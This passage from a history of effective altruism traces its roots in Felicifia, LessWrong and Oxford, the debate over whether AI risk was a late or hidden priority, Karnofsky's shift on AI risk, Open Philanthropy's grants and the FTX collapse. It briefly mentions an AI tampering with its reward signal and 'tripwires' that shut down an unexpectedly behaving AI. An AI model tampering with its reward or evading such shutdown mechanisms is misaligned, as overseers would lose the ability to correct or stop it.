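In 2025 American prosecutors charged people linked to the group with killing a landlord in California, who had been a witness in an earlier case against members of the group, and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont, who was shot during a traffic stop. They charged LaSota with firearms offences. Neither killing has any obvious connection to the Basilisk. LaSota's writings show that the idea frightened her, but they are much weaker evidence that it led anyone to violence. Anna Salamon, who had known the Bay Area community from its early years, put more weight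 on a wider belief that AI would either solve every problem or kill everybody, which she said already created some of the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

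## How the communities merged and what their members believed

In December 2010, about five months after Yudkowsky deleted the Basilisk post, Roko ran a contest on LessWrong for the best explanation of how to give effectively. The blogger Scott Alexander won with the essay "Efficient Charity: Do Unto Others...". Jeff Kaufman's *When Did EA Start?* (2023) counts the contest as an early sign of a movement, because several people were working together to put shared ideas into a form that would spread. He thinks the effective altruism movement did not exist at the start of 2008 and certainly did by March 2012.

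### Felicifia, Oxford and LessWrong

*Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) traces the movement to four overlapping communities: the Singularity Institute and LessWrong, GiveWell and its main donors, Felicifia, and the Oxford charities. Jacy Reese Anthis, a teenager in rural Texas, had decided at 12 that the best action is the one that spreads the most happiness. Around 2008 he learned that this view already had a name, and he found Felicifia soon afterwards. In January 2010 he asked its users what career a high-school student with his views should choose. They suggested earning money to donate, working directly for a cause, or building a movement.

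MacAskill and Todd began advising students on the same choice a year later. According to Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), they chose the name 80,000 Hours after a discussion on Felicifia. MacAskill posted on the forum, as did Rob Wiblin, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried visited regularly in the early 2010s and has credited Felicifia with introducing him to effective altruism.

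Anthis writes most about Felicifia because he knew it best. Ryan Carey, who helped run the forum, ranked it only third or fourth in importance among the four communities. He thought it gave people who lived far from any organisation a way to meet, while the Oxford group built most of the institutions.

Some ideas seem to have arisen independently in several places. A Felicifia user called Edward Miller proposed judging causes by "Utility, Attainability, and Obscurity", meaning how much good is at stake, whether anyone can achieve it, and how few people are already trying. About four years later, Karnofsky published almost the same criteria, calling them importance, tractability and neglectedness. A Felicifia reader commenting on Kaufman's post estimated a 90 per cent chance that Karnofsky had never seen Miller's version.

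Felicifia's users raised concerns about AI from the site's early days. In 2007 Shulman wrote there that he had studied existential risks for years and had concluded that an AI with badly specified goals was the largest of them. He planned to earn a large income and give most of it to the problem. He thought utilitarians should put significant effort into learning about it even if they doubted that anyone would build such an AI in the coming decades, because the stakes were much higher than in vaccine research. Jason Matheny, who had made the calculation about asteroids, was inclined to agree, but he asked for something more rigorous to read. He had forwarded Yudkowsky's essays to other people, and their informal style had not impressed them.

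In Oxford, Ord had known Bostrom since 2003, and he later wrote that Bostrom had probably introduced him to existential risk on the day they met. Gleiberman found that the two were working together by 2004, that Ord was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute when he thought of Giving What We Can, and that Bostrom helped design its first logo. In the United States, Nick Beckstead and two other philosophy students started the first American chapter of Giving What We Can at Rutgers University in 2010. The next year Beckstead won an essay contest at Bostrom's institute with an extract from his thesis on existential risk.

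Information also travelled the other way. In early 2009 Anna Salamon had to explain to Yudkowsky in a LessWrong comment what GiveWell was. By the end of 2010 the site's users were competing to write the best introduction to GiveWell's kind of charity.

### The name and the first summit

The groups had no common name for what they were doing. In March 2012, three months after the seventeen people in Oxford had held their vote, Kaufman's *A Name for a Movement?* listed eight candidates, including Smart Giving, Optimal Philanthropy, Efficient Charity and Effective Altruism. Kaufman preferred Smart Giving or Effective Giving.

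According to *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*, the Oxford organisers had tried to choose each part of the name separately, asking for one word for the moral attitude (such as "altruist", "do-gooder" or "consequentialist"), one for its intensity (such as "hardcore" or "evidence-based") and one for the type of group. Michelle Hutchinson, who was about to join the staff, liked "rational altruism", which GiveWell also used for a while. People at Leverage Research, an American group that wanted to expand the movement, preferred "strategic altruism". The chosen phrase, "effective altruism", spread through a Facebook group in November 2012 and then through a TED talk by Peter Singer, posted online in May 2013.

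Of Kaufman's eight names, only "effective altruism" does not refer to giving, aid, charity or philanthropy. This mattered for people worried about AI. In 2011 members of Giving What We Can still promised to give to organisations that fight poverty in developing countries. A donor who gave only to the Singularity Institute could not have kept that pledge but could be an effective altruist.

The earliest known use of the phrase "effective altruism" was in 2003, as the heading of an SL4 wiki page that openly favoured AI. The page praised a gift of $1,000 to an AIDS foundation, but recommended work towards the Singularity as "the most effectively altruistic" work then available. There is no sign that the people who adopted the phrase in Oxford in 2011 had this page in mind.

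Leverage Research organised the first Effective Altruism Summit in the summer of 2013. About 60 people met in a house in California, according to HuffPost. Peter Thiel, an investor, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, spoke alongside Singer and Karnofsky. Staff from the Center for Applied Rationality taught classes. Geoff Anders, who ran Leverage, explained in CFAR's *Helping Effective Altruists Be Even More Effective* that he had invited them because he considered rationality an essential part of effective altruism, and that many of their techniques could each make a person at least 10 per cent more effective. (He gave no evidence for the figure.)

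Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, described the gathering a few days later in *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (2013). He ordered the areas roughly by how large and visible they were:

1. reducing poverty
2. "meta" work, such as career advice and building the movement
3. the far future, including existential risk
4. animal suffering

He wrote that many people worked on several of these at once because they were unsure about both the facts and their values. The list became so standard that a member later complained it had made people overlook causes nobody had thought of yet.

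The summit also gave people ideas about recruitment. A student trying to start an effective altruism club commented on the LessWrong copy of *Four focus areas of effective altruism* that the friends he told about it did not share his intuitions and found the idea odd. He took the advice of a speaker from the summit to start a club for rationality and self-improvement instead. The speaker said it would attract people who did not think of themselves as saving the world, and that "the world savers" could influence them over time.

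### Was AI a late arrival?

Many journalists and some academics have described effective altruism as a movement of frugal donors who paid for bednets until philosophers and technology billionaires drew them towards AI. On this account, concern about existential risk came late and departed from the movement's original aim. William MacAskill encouraged this impression in 2022, when he wrote that the thought of helping unknown future people had "initially left me cold".

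Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues that existential risk was central to effective altruism from the beginning, and that leaders presented the movement to the public as being about poverty while committed members discussed AI among themselves. She has "no doubt" that the leaders believe they are doing good. Her evidence comes from 4,836 documents that people in or near the movement posted online, including 106 from Felicifia and 242 from LessWrong.

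According to Gleiberman, the same phrases had one meaning for newcomers and another for insiders:

| Phrase | For the public | For committed members |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People far away matter as much as neighbours | People in the far future matter as much as people today |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials of aid programmes | Expected-value calculations based on personal estimates |
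| Openness to unusual ideas | Funding eye operations rather than guide dogs | Putting AI risk ahead of poverty |
| The most effective charities | GiveWell's recommendations | Groups such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute |

Her best document is a 2011 conversation on Felicifia. A high-school student remarked that High Impact Careers, which later became 80,000 Hours, always seemed to talk about saving lives. A user called Utilitymonster, who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, thought this was exactly right. The group should talk publicly about saving lives, Utilitymonster wrote, but "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". If an excellent opportunity to reduce existential risk came up later, the organisation could direct resources to it. Utilitymonster said that Giving What We Can's most dedicated members were very interested in existential risk, and estimated that 10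 to 15 per cent of its ordinary members were too.

In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that new effective altruists tend to start with poverty or animals and are often later convinced by the arguments about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he valued the rest of effective altruism only for bringing people to "the actual plot". Two years later he argued that existential risk could not be the movement's public face, because only sending money to Africa immediately struck everyone as good. Scott Alexander, whose prize-winning 2010 essay had been about ordinary charity, supported charities working on AI risk but agreed that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

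Some newcomers felt misled. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, said that the contrast between the public material and the leaders' views reminded him of "a conspiracy or a church", although he was happy with the focus on the far future. Others complained of a bait and switch, and a guide for local groups now advises organisers to mention AI early so that nobody feels tricked.

These documents refute the claim that the movement took up AI late. They also show that several influential people wanted to play AI down, and that at least one person who claimed to be a leader in Oxford recommended this before the movement had its name. They are weaker evidence that the whole movement followed such a plan. Gleiberman chose the most telling passages from thousands of documents and did not count how many leaders agreed with them. She avoided interviews because she expected people to be less candid in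 them, so she could not ask the writers what they had meant. Yudkowsky and Alexander did not run the poverty charities, and their remarks date from shortly before the first summit or after it.

GiveWell in particular does not look like a public front. It supplied most of the recommendations that made the movement famous, and its founders were doubtful about charities working on AI. Karnofsky argued with Crowley and Beckstead in 2010 and criticized literal expected-value estimates a year later, which was unlikely to lead donors towards the Singularity Institute.

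The supposed secret was also easy to find. Anyone could read Felicifia and LessWrong, and Muehlhauser's 2013 list included MIRI among the movement's organisations. *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), an announcement posted on LessWrong, described existential risk reduction as part of the movement "more than ever". Singer's popular 2015 book discussed Bostrom and MIRI in its final chapter, though only as one of the more remote topics that philosophers enjoy. Gleiberman herself calls the agenda "hidden in plain sight", which seems a fair description of how it looked to newspaper readers, who were far more likely to see MacAskill's articles on poverty than a utilitarian forum.

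By the late 2010s the movement's official material overemphasised AI. From late 2017 to early 2021 its main website had at least three articles on AI or the long-term future and none on global poverty. One reader calculated that AI took up 45.7 per cent of the pages on causes in the second edition of the movement's handbook. It is therefore unlikely that the organisation publishing this material was trying to hide its interest in AI from beginners.

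The ambiguity Gleiberman describes can also have an innocent cause. People who want to do as much good as possible may favor bednets if they think nobody can predictably influence the distant future, and AI safety if they think somebody can. A person can also move from the second column of her table to the third because an argument persuades them. Singer had said that distance in space doesn't make suffering less important, and it is easy to extend that claim to distance in time.

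### What participants remember

In the comments on Kaufman's post, Muehlhauser called the usual story of a recent "pivot to longtermism" mostly wrong. He said all four of his focus areas had been major themes at the 2013 summit and, as he remembered it, for at least a few years before. His account is consistent with Gleiberman's dates but not with her claim of secrecy.

Another commenter thought the movement had started out open to any cause and had gradually come to favour long-term ones through years of discussion. Kaufman suggested that many people, or possibly only he himself, had always agreed that future people matter but had not seen any practical way to help them. A third commenter said the complaint was that existential risk had grown from one cause among several into the dominant one, and that nobody denied it had been there from the beginning.

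People who answered a 2023 EA Forum question, *What's the social historical story of EA's longtermist turn*, mostly attributed the change to the movement's leaders. One recalled that a minority from LessWrong had always considered AI risk supremely important, and that this view was unusually common among staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Around 2014, people on Facebook were saying that some of them saw work on poverty as a way to funnel people towards AI. From about 2015, those worried about AI persuaded other leaders one at a time, including Karnofsky. Another respondent gave more weight to events outside the movement, especially the unexpectedly fast progress of deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies modern AI.

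These memories were recorded nearly a decade later, and people who left in disappointment probably didn't answer. But the memories fit the documents from the time better than either simple story does. Existential risk had strong support among the founders and much less among ordinary members, and some founders thought it wiser not to begin with it. It became dominant as more leaders changed their minds and AI improved. We can't tell from the early documents how much of that change came from good arguments and how much from the opinions of a few respected people.

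MacAskill's two statements may be compatible on this reading, because he could have approved of work on existential risk in 2012 and taken years longer to accept that the far future matters more than anything else. Still, a reader who knew only the later statement would not guess that he had been recommending the cause a decade earlier.

### Where members came from and which causes they chose

Peter Hurford and three colleagues carried out the first large survey of the movement, *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*. Of the people who responded, 813 considered themselves effective altruists, and 31 per cent had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. LessWrong, GiveWell and personal contact were the three most common reasons people gave for becoming more involved. By the EA Survey of 2020, the share who had first heard of the movement through LessWrong had fallen to 8.2 per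 cent. The share could have fallen without fewer people coming through LessWrong, because by then the movement's own books, conferences and student groups were bringing in many others.

In the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, 21.7 per cent of respondents called themselves effective altruists. Nearly four in five did not, so "merged" is too strong a word for the two communities as a whole, though it describes their most active members better.

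All these surveys relied on volunteers. The organisers of the 2014 survey warned that their sample might not represent effective altruists in general. If news of the survey spread more widely on LessWrong than among donors to GiveWell's charities, the 31 per cent figure is too high.

The 2014 survey also asked which causes people supported, and they could choose more than one. The EA Forum's history of the movement gives these results:

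| Cause | Share who supported it |
|---|---|
| Global poverty | 71% |
| At least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" | 54% |
| Charities that promote or study effective giving | 51% |

The first two shares add up to 125 per cent, so at least a quarter of respondents supported both poverty relief and work on the long-term future. The community was therefore not split into two separate camps, one deceiving the other. Interest in the long-term future also extended beyond the respondents who came from LessWrong. Even if all of them supported one of the three long-term options, at least 23 per cent of the sample supported one and had come from elsewhere.

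Respondents donated to more traditional causes than their stated support suggested. The three charities that received the most from them were GiveWell's top recommendations for 2013, which worked on malaria, parasitic worms and cash transfers, and MIRI came fourth.

In the 2019 survey, 22 per cent of respondents said that since joining they had switched from another cause to the long-term future or existential risk. This supports MacAskill's 2012 remark about how people tend to change their minds. But a survey of current members leaves out everyone who quit, and Gleiberman reports that many people who resisted the new emphasis have drifted away since 2018. If so, the average member could have become more worried about AI because people who disagreed had left, even if nobody was persuaded.

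### What members believed about ethics

In surveys of both communities, consequentialism has been the most popular answer to questions about moral theory. It is hard to infer members' views on existential risk from this answer, because consequentialists disagree about nearly everything that matters to the subject, including whether extinction would be the worst possible event or a relief.

In *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, Muehlhauser wrote that many effective altruists value future people about as much as present ones, and "therefore" think nearly all potential value lies in the far future. A commenter on the LessWrong copy soon pointed out that this conclusion also requires the claim that creating good lives is important. Muehlhauser accepted that his first point was not sufficient and removed the "therefore".

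Beckstead replied that people who reject this further claim may still accept his main conclusion. He argued that those who care mostly about suffering should still try to improve the far future, because nearly all the suffering that could ever happen also lies there. He said his thesis assumed that a future shaped by humans would be good, as he thought most people would assume.

Brian Tomasik, one of Felicifia's most active members, didn't accept that assumption. He estimated that, by the trade-offs ordinary people make between pleasure and pain, the future would contain between 2 and 50 times as much happiness as suffering. But he called those trade-offs "insane" because they imply that a few days or weeks of good life could make up for a minute of medieval torture. By his own standards, he thought the future was almost certain to be bad on balance.

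The disagreement comes down to one number. Suppose the future contains ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering. For a utilitarian who gives the two equal weight, it is well worth protecting. For one who counts suffering 20 times as heavily, it contains twice as much bad as good, and preventing extinction could make things worse. (Tomasik still saw about a 30 per cent chance that humans should settle space, in case they could prevent suffering elsewhere.)

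A commenter tried to test Tomasik's weights against what people do for others, noting that they don't put down a pet with a painful but treatable injury and that they choose to have children who will certainly feel some pain. Another objected that by "insane" Tomasik meant only "different from mine". The philosopher David Pearce, who gives priority to preventing suffering, suggested as a compromise that utilitarians of different kinds might all accept a future in which nobody's experience ever falls below neutral.

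The number of utilitarians in a survey can't explain the movement's concern about AI. Even if utilitarians were more likely than others to rank AI first, that could have several causes. People who found the movement through LessWrong would have read Yudkowsky on both ethics and AI, and might have accepted his views on each for separate reasons. People who became worried about AI might have taken up utilitarian language because their new friends used it. Only a survey that followed the same people over time could start to separate these possibilities, and even then the influence of friends would be hard to measure.

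Strict utilitarianism has probably become less important in effective altruism. Anthis thinks "die-hard utilitarians" made up a far smaller share of the people who joined around 2022 than of those who joined between 2008 and 2012. Concern about AI grew over the same period. In *What's the social historical story of EA's longtermist turn*, one person noted that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who became the movement's largest donor, says he is not a longtermist and that Karnofsky isn't much of one either.

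## How charitable money moved towards AI risk

The largest charitable funder of AI safety grew out of GiveWell. Holden Karnofsky, who led its move into AI safety, had declined for years to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. He changed his mind mainly because he found that AI researchers had no good answer to the institute's arguments.

### A budget of half a million dollars

The institute had a budget of $541,080 in 2009. By 2012 nearly all its staff earned between $42,000 and $48,000 a year, in one of the most expensive parts of the United States. When LessWrong users asked whether this was too much, Luke Muehlhauser replied that on lower pay he could not afford taxis and would lose three hours of work on existential risk taking buses to see an eye doctor.

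Someone also stole $118,803 from the institute, or 22 per cent of its 2009 budget. Karnofsky dated the theft to 2009 and Muehlhauser to 2010. Muehlhauser said that nobody had been watching the accounts closely enough to notice sooner, and that the institute had since won court judgments to recover much of the money.

Readers kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute. In 2010 Karnofsky wrote for GiveWell that the people around the institute shared many of GiveWell's values, because they put doing good first and thought hard about how to do it. But GiveWell then recommended only proven programmes that could use more money, which excluded research on future AI. In September 2011 it announced GiveWell Labs, a project open to any cause, so it could no longer say the institute fell outside its scope.

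### Karnofsky's critique of May 2012

In May 2012 Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong to explain why GiveWell still would not recommend the institute. He thought the institute's work would probably increase the risk of extinction, if it affected that risk at all.

He made three objections to its ideas about AI. For the first, he supposed that the institute had built a superintelligence, written a formal argument that its goals were safe, and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail unless people can test them and correct their mistakes, and this plan allowed no tests. He quoted Wei Dai's point that cryptographers still find errors in security proofs after decades of practice.

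Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps compares routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then start driving. Karnofsky believed that nearly all software worked as a tool, and that a very intelligent tool would be much safer than an agent. He thought such a tool could even help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the institute's earlier theories unnecessary.

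Finally, Karnofsky thought the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. Specialised programs might change the world so much before general AI arrived that a theory written in 2012 would be useless. He had raised this a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) discussed "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began to behave unexpectedly. Tallinn admitted that it was hard to judge the value of such tools so far in advance, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his worry. He compared some of the institute's work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He thought there was an over 90 per cent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant.

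Karnofsky's two figures together give the institute's theory less than a 1 per cent chance of being both relevant and successful. Someone who accepted both objections could still keep donating, on the argument that even a tiny chance is enough when billions of lives are at stake. He again dismissed this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that Yudkowsky rejected it too. Karnofsky also thought the work might do harm, in which case more lives at stake would mean more harm.

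The rest of the critique was about the organisation. Karnofsky had seen no prominent expert endorse its specific arguments. Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported it, but he suspected from their talks that they disagreed with it. He saw little evidence for its apparent belief that its staff were unusually rational. He had enjoyed the Sequences, but said that writing well about rationality doesn't prove that someone is rational, just as writing good essays about basketball doesn't prove that someone can play it. The staff also seemed to him to spend most of their time on blogging and rationality training instead of AI.

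He nevertheless considered existential risk a promising cause. He suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation. Commenters on his draft included Dario Amodei, Nick Beckstead and Cari Tuna, who had recently set up the foundation Good Ventures with her husband, Dustin Moskovitz.

### The institute's replies

Muehlhauser had also read the draft. He said that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. In the comments he listed what the institute had gained since September 2011, including a strategic plan, a working donor database, monthly progress reports and several people checking its bank accounts. When he became director and called the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

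A colleague suggested that these improvements had depended on more money. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that most of them came straight from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits, and he blamed "a gap in general rationality". The admission was awkward because the organisation ran workshops on rationality. Yudkowsky instead said that he had never been able to run an organisation and had known it, and that the people he had hoped would run this one had not succeeded either.

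In June Yudkowsky replied to the argument about tools. He said that a program has to search an enormous number of possible plans, and that "just show me the best one" does not specify how to search or what counts as best. Finding a way to solve any Rubik's Cube in 20 moves took decades of research, so he argued that a tool that could beat human researchers would need to do original research and write its own code. People also could not check most of its advice. If they asked only for accurate predictions, it might tell a sick person that death was certain, and the resulting despair could make the prediction come true.

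He added that much software already acts without human approval, including factory robots and programs that trade shares in a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky had the better argument on this question, and Karnofsky later conceded much of it. Yudkowsky's reply did less to answer the objection that nobody should stake the world on an untested theory.

### The conversation of January 2014

In January 2014 Karnofsky's team began a short investigation of AI risk. The same month he met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to find out why they disagreed. In the record of the meeting, *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky said he preferred to talk about global catastrophic risks, a wider category that includes disasters most people would survive.

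On a whiteboard, Karnofsky drew a graph of living standards that stayed flat for most of history and rose sharply after the Industrial Revolution. He didn't think anyone fully understood why this growth had started, so he couldn't be confident that it would start again after a collapse. He therefore thought a disaster that ended it should frighten people about as much as extinction. He found it silly to sort disasters by whether one could imagine them killing everybody.

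Yudkowsky replied that if nearly all value lies in the distant future, an event with a 90 per cent chance of destroying that future is 90 times as bad as one with a 1 per cent chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought that a disaster caused by a threat such as bioterrorism or climate change would almost certainly fall short of extinction. Yudkowsky agreed with him about climate change.

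The disagreement was mostly about AI. Suppose a terrible pandemic is ten times as likely as an AI disaster, but only one in 100 such pandemics would permanently end civilisation, compared with nine in ten AI disasters. AI disasters then account for nine times as much of the expected loss of the future as pandemics do. Someone who expects AI to go well, as Karnofsky then did, has little reason to treat extinction as a separate subject. Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would be decisive at over 50 per cent.

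The two sides agreed on more than either had expected. Karnofsky complained that people kept sending him Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* as proof that existential risk came first, although it doesn't address whether other people were already dealing with the problem. Yudkowsky said that such reasoning "can't possibly be right", because at some level of spending on existential risk, the next dollar would do more good in malaria prevention. He reread the paper and still thought it correct, but wished it had included this point.

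Karnofsky also doubted that value rises in proportion to the number of people. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with dirt on it. He wanted to clean off the dirt, meaning present suffering, but suspected that extending the canvas would matter less and less. He gave two plausible views of the world roughly equal weight, even if one implied far larger numbers. Yudkowsky objected that this could lead people to ignore real dangers. He imagined a lottery ticket that pays its buyer $1 but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing a stranger $1 million. The average harm is $10 a ticket, yet people who disregard small probabilities will keep buying.

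When asked how much money he would need before funding work on such risks, Karnofsky said less than Good Ventures already had. Yudkowsky guessed that AI safety research could use about $10 million a year before extra money became much less effective.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Karnofsky's team chose causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford mathematician, later turned similar criteria into a formula that 80,000 Hours adopted:

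good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

- **Importance** is the good done by solving the whole problem.
- **Tractability** is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources devoted to it.
- **Neglectedness** is the proportion by which one extra dollar increases those resources, or 1 divided by current spending.

For AI, suppose there is a 10 per cent risk that it kills all 8 billion people now alive, and that doubling the world's spending of $10 million a year would remove 1 per cent of this risk. Removing the whole risk would save 800 million lives on average. An extra dollar therefore saves 800 million × 0.01 ÷ 10 million, or 0.8 of a life, which comes to $1.25 per life. The formula treats progress as proportional to money, so it works only for fairly small increases. The next table changes these made-up inputs.

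| Change to the inputs | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| None | $1.25 |
| The risk is 1%, not 10% | $12.50 |
| The world already spends $1 billion a year | $125 |
| Doubling the effort removes 0.001% of the risk, not 1% | $1,250 |
| The world spends $1 billion and doubling removes 0.001% | $125,000 |
| Extra work has no effect | No lives saved at any price |

The result depends most on tractability, because it is the input people know least about. A donor can roughly add up what others spend. Informed people's estimates of the risk differ greatly, but many fall between 1 and 50 per cent. For tractability, guesses of one part in 100 and one part in 100,000 can both sound reasonable, and the true figure could be negative if the research helps companies build dangerous systems sooner.

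In the formula, counting 10^14 future people makes the problem about 12,500 times as important and lowers the price in the fifth row from $125,000 to $10. So only donors who doubt that work on AI risk achieves much need to count future people to prefer it to bednets.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky describes how his view changed. For years he had treated the lack of expert support as the strongest evidence against the institute. He assumed that some group of computer scientists had good counterarguments but hadn't bothered to publish them.

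Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly weren't interested in the institute's questions, or feared that discussing them would look unserious, but they did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and expected AI researchers to ignore or mock it, since its argument was close to the one the institute had been making for years. But Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of them used his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 persuaded him that there were no hidden counterarguments.

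He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get a high score. This method might make a useful agent easier to build than a useful tool, and people would find it hard to see how either reached its decisions.

This was a good reason to stop treating the experts' silence as a refutation, but a weaker reason to think the danger was large, because researchers who have never studied a question provide little evidence either way. Karnofsky's new friends may also have influenced him. He shared a house with Beckstead. He considered his social circle a fairly minor factor, but listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

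In May 2016, Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defined "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He then used the three criteria to argue for making AI a priority. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, and he was more confident that it was at least 1 per cent. He worried about people misusing such AI and about accidents in which a powerful system pursued the wrong goal. He did not think a catastrophic accident especially likely, because he expected people to take precautions.

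Few funders supported this work, so he considered the cause highly neglected. His main doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable, but he now thought researchers could make progress on specific technical problems, such as how to stop a program from tampering with its reward signal. Even if the first projects failed, they would train people who might be useful later. His team approached 35 AI researchers for their views, spoke to 25, and met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. However, a few prominent researchers it suspected of being very sceptical declined to talk.

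Karnofsky's case for worrying about AI depended less on future generations than Bostrom's did. The journalist Klein, in *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, introduced this worry as something people arrive at by giving moral weight to everyone who might ever live, which describes Bostrom's argument better. Karnofsky did care about the long term. In an earlier post for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that people who contributed to past progress had made a major difference to those alive today, and perhaps a much larger one to later generations. He also reasoned in terms of expected value, and mentioned that misuse of AI might have permanent effects.

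But Karnofsky's main reasons were that the technology might arrive within 20 years, that it could cause a global catastrophe and that few people were working on the problem. All three apply even if only people now alive count. If transformative AI had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, a figure he did not give, then combining that with his 10 per cent would give a risk of 0.5 per cent, or 40 million expected deaths. If doubling the existing $10 million of spending removed 1 per cent of that risk, the extra money would save a life for every $25. AI work would save more lives per dollar than bednets unless doubling the spending removed less than about one part in 16,000 of the risk. Counting future generations strengthened the case and made it less sensitive to pessimism about the research, but Karnofsky could have reached the same decision without them.

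### Open Philanthropy's first AI grants

GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project, which mainly advised Moskovitz and Tuna and separated from GiveWell in 2017. Its AI grants began small and grew quickly:

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for research grants | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.5 million |
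| 2017 | OpenAI, over three years | $30 million |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Washington, over five years | $55 million |

The 2015 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. By October 2016, Open Philanthropy had given a total of about $7.5 million to AI risk, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). That was already nearly 14 times the Singularity Institute's 2009 budget, and the grant to OpenAI was four times that $7.5 million.

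Open Philanthropy's AI programme had made more than 240 grants, according to an archived page from the organisation. In a 2023 survey of the field's funding on the EA Forum, Stephen McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety, roughly 12 per cent of its total giving. AI had become one of its largest causes, but most of its money went to other causes, much of it to global health.

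### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, AI safety seemed to have a second very large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried. MacAskill had encouraged him as a student to earn to give. Bankman-Fried went into trading, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became a billionaire in his twenties.

In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Beckstead ran it and MacAskill advised it. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had promised about $160 million to work on AI, pandemics and other causes. That month it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could greatly change its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

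FTX had let Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, use money belonging to the exchange's customers. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in early November 2022, FTX was about $8 billion short. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients who had already been paid later had to return the money. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation that year.

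A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March.

### Why repeated double-or-nothing bets end in ruin

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, and would keep playing double or nothing. Cowen objected that this would end with nothing left. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

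Each bet multiplies the average result by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so someone who strictly maximizes expected value should always accept another. After n bets, the average is 1.02^n times the starting sum, but the chance of having anything left is 0.51^n.

| Bets | Chance of having anything left | Amount left if every bet wins | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 times the start | 1.02 times the start |
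| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 times | 1.22 times |
| 20 | 1 in 706,000 | about 1 million times | 1.49 times |
| 50 | 1 in 418 trillion | about 1,100 trillion times | 2.69 times |

If 1,000 people each start with a dollar and make ten such bets, about one of them will end up with $1,024 and the rest will have nothing. That one person's winnings raise the group's average by 22 per cent. Someone betting a single Earth, or a single fortune, has no other players to share winnings with. A player who always accepts the next bet never spends the money, and the chance of ruin gets closer to certainty with each bet.

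The usual way for a gambler to avoid this is to stake only part of the money. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly published a rule for finding the stake that makes a fortune grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet, the share of the fortune to stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 2 per cent. After 1,000 bets of that size, a typical player would be about 22 per cent richer.

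Bankman-Fried had argued on Twitter in 2020 that people who meant to give their money away should risk more than Kelly's rule allows. This makes some sense for a donor who supplies, say, a thousandth of a cause's money. A tenth house does little for its owner, but a donor's tenth million dollars may buy nearly as many bednets as the first, and if the donor loses the money, other donors will carry on. The argument fails for someone who supplies a large part of the money, as Bankman-Fried did in 2022. A second billion would probably have achieved less than the first, because researchers and good projects were limited, and losing the first billion left organisations unable to pay their staff.

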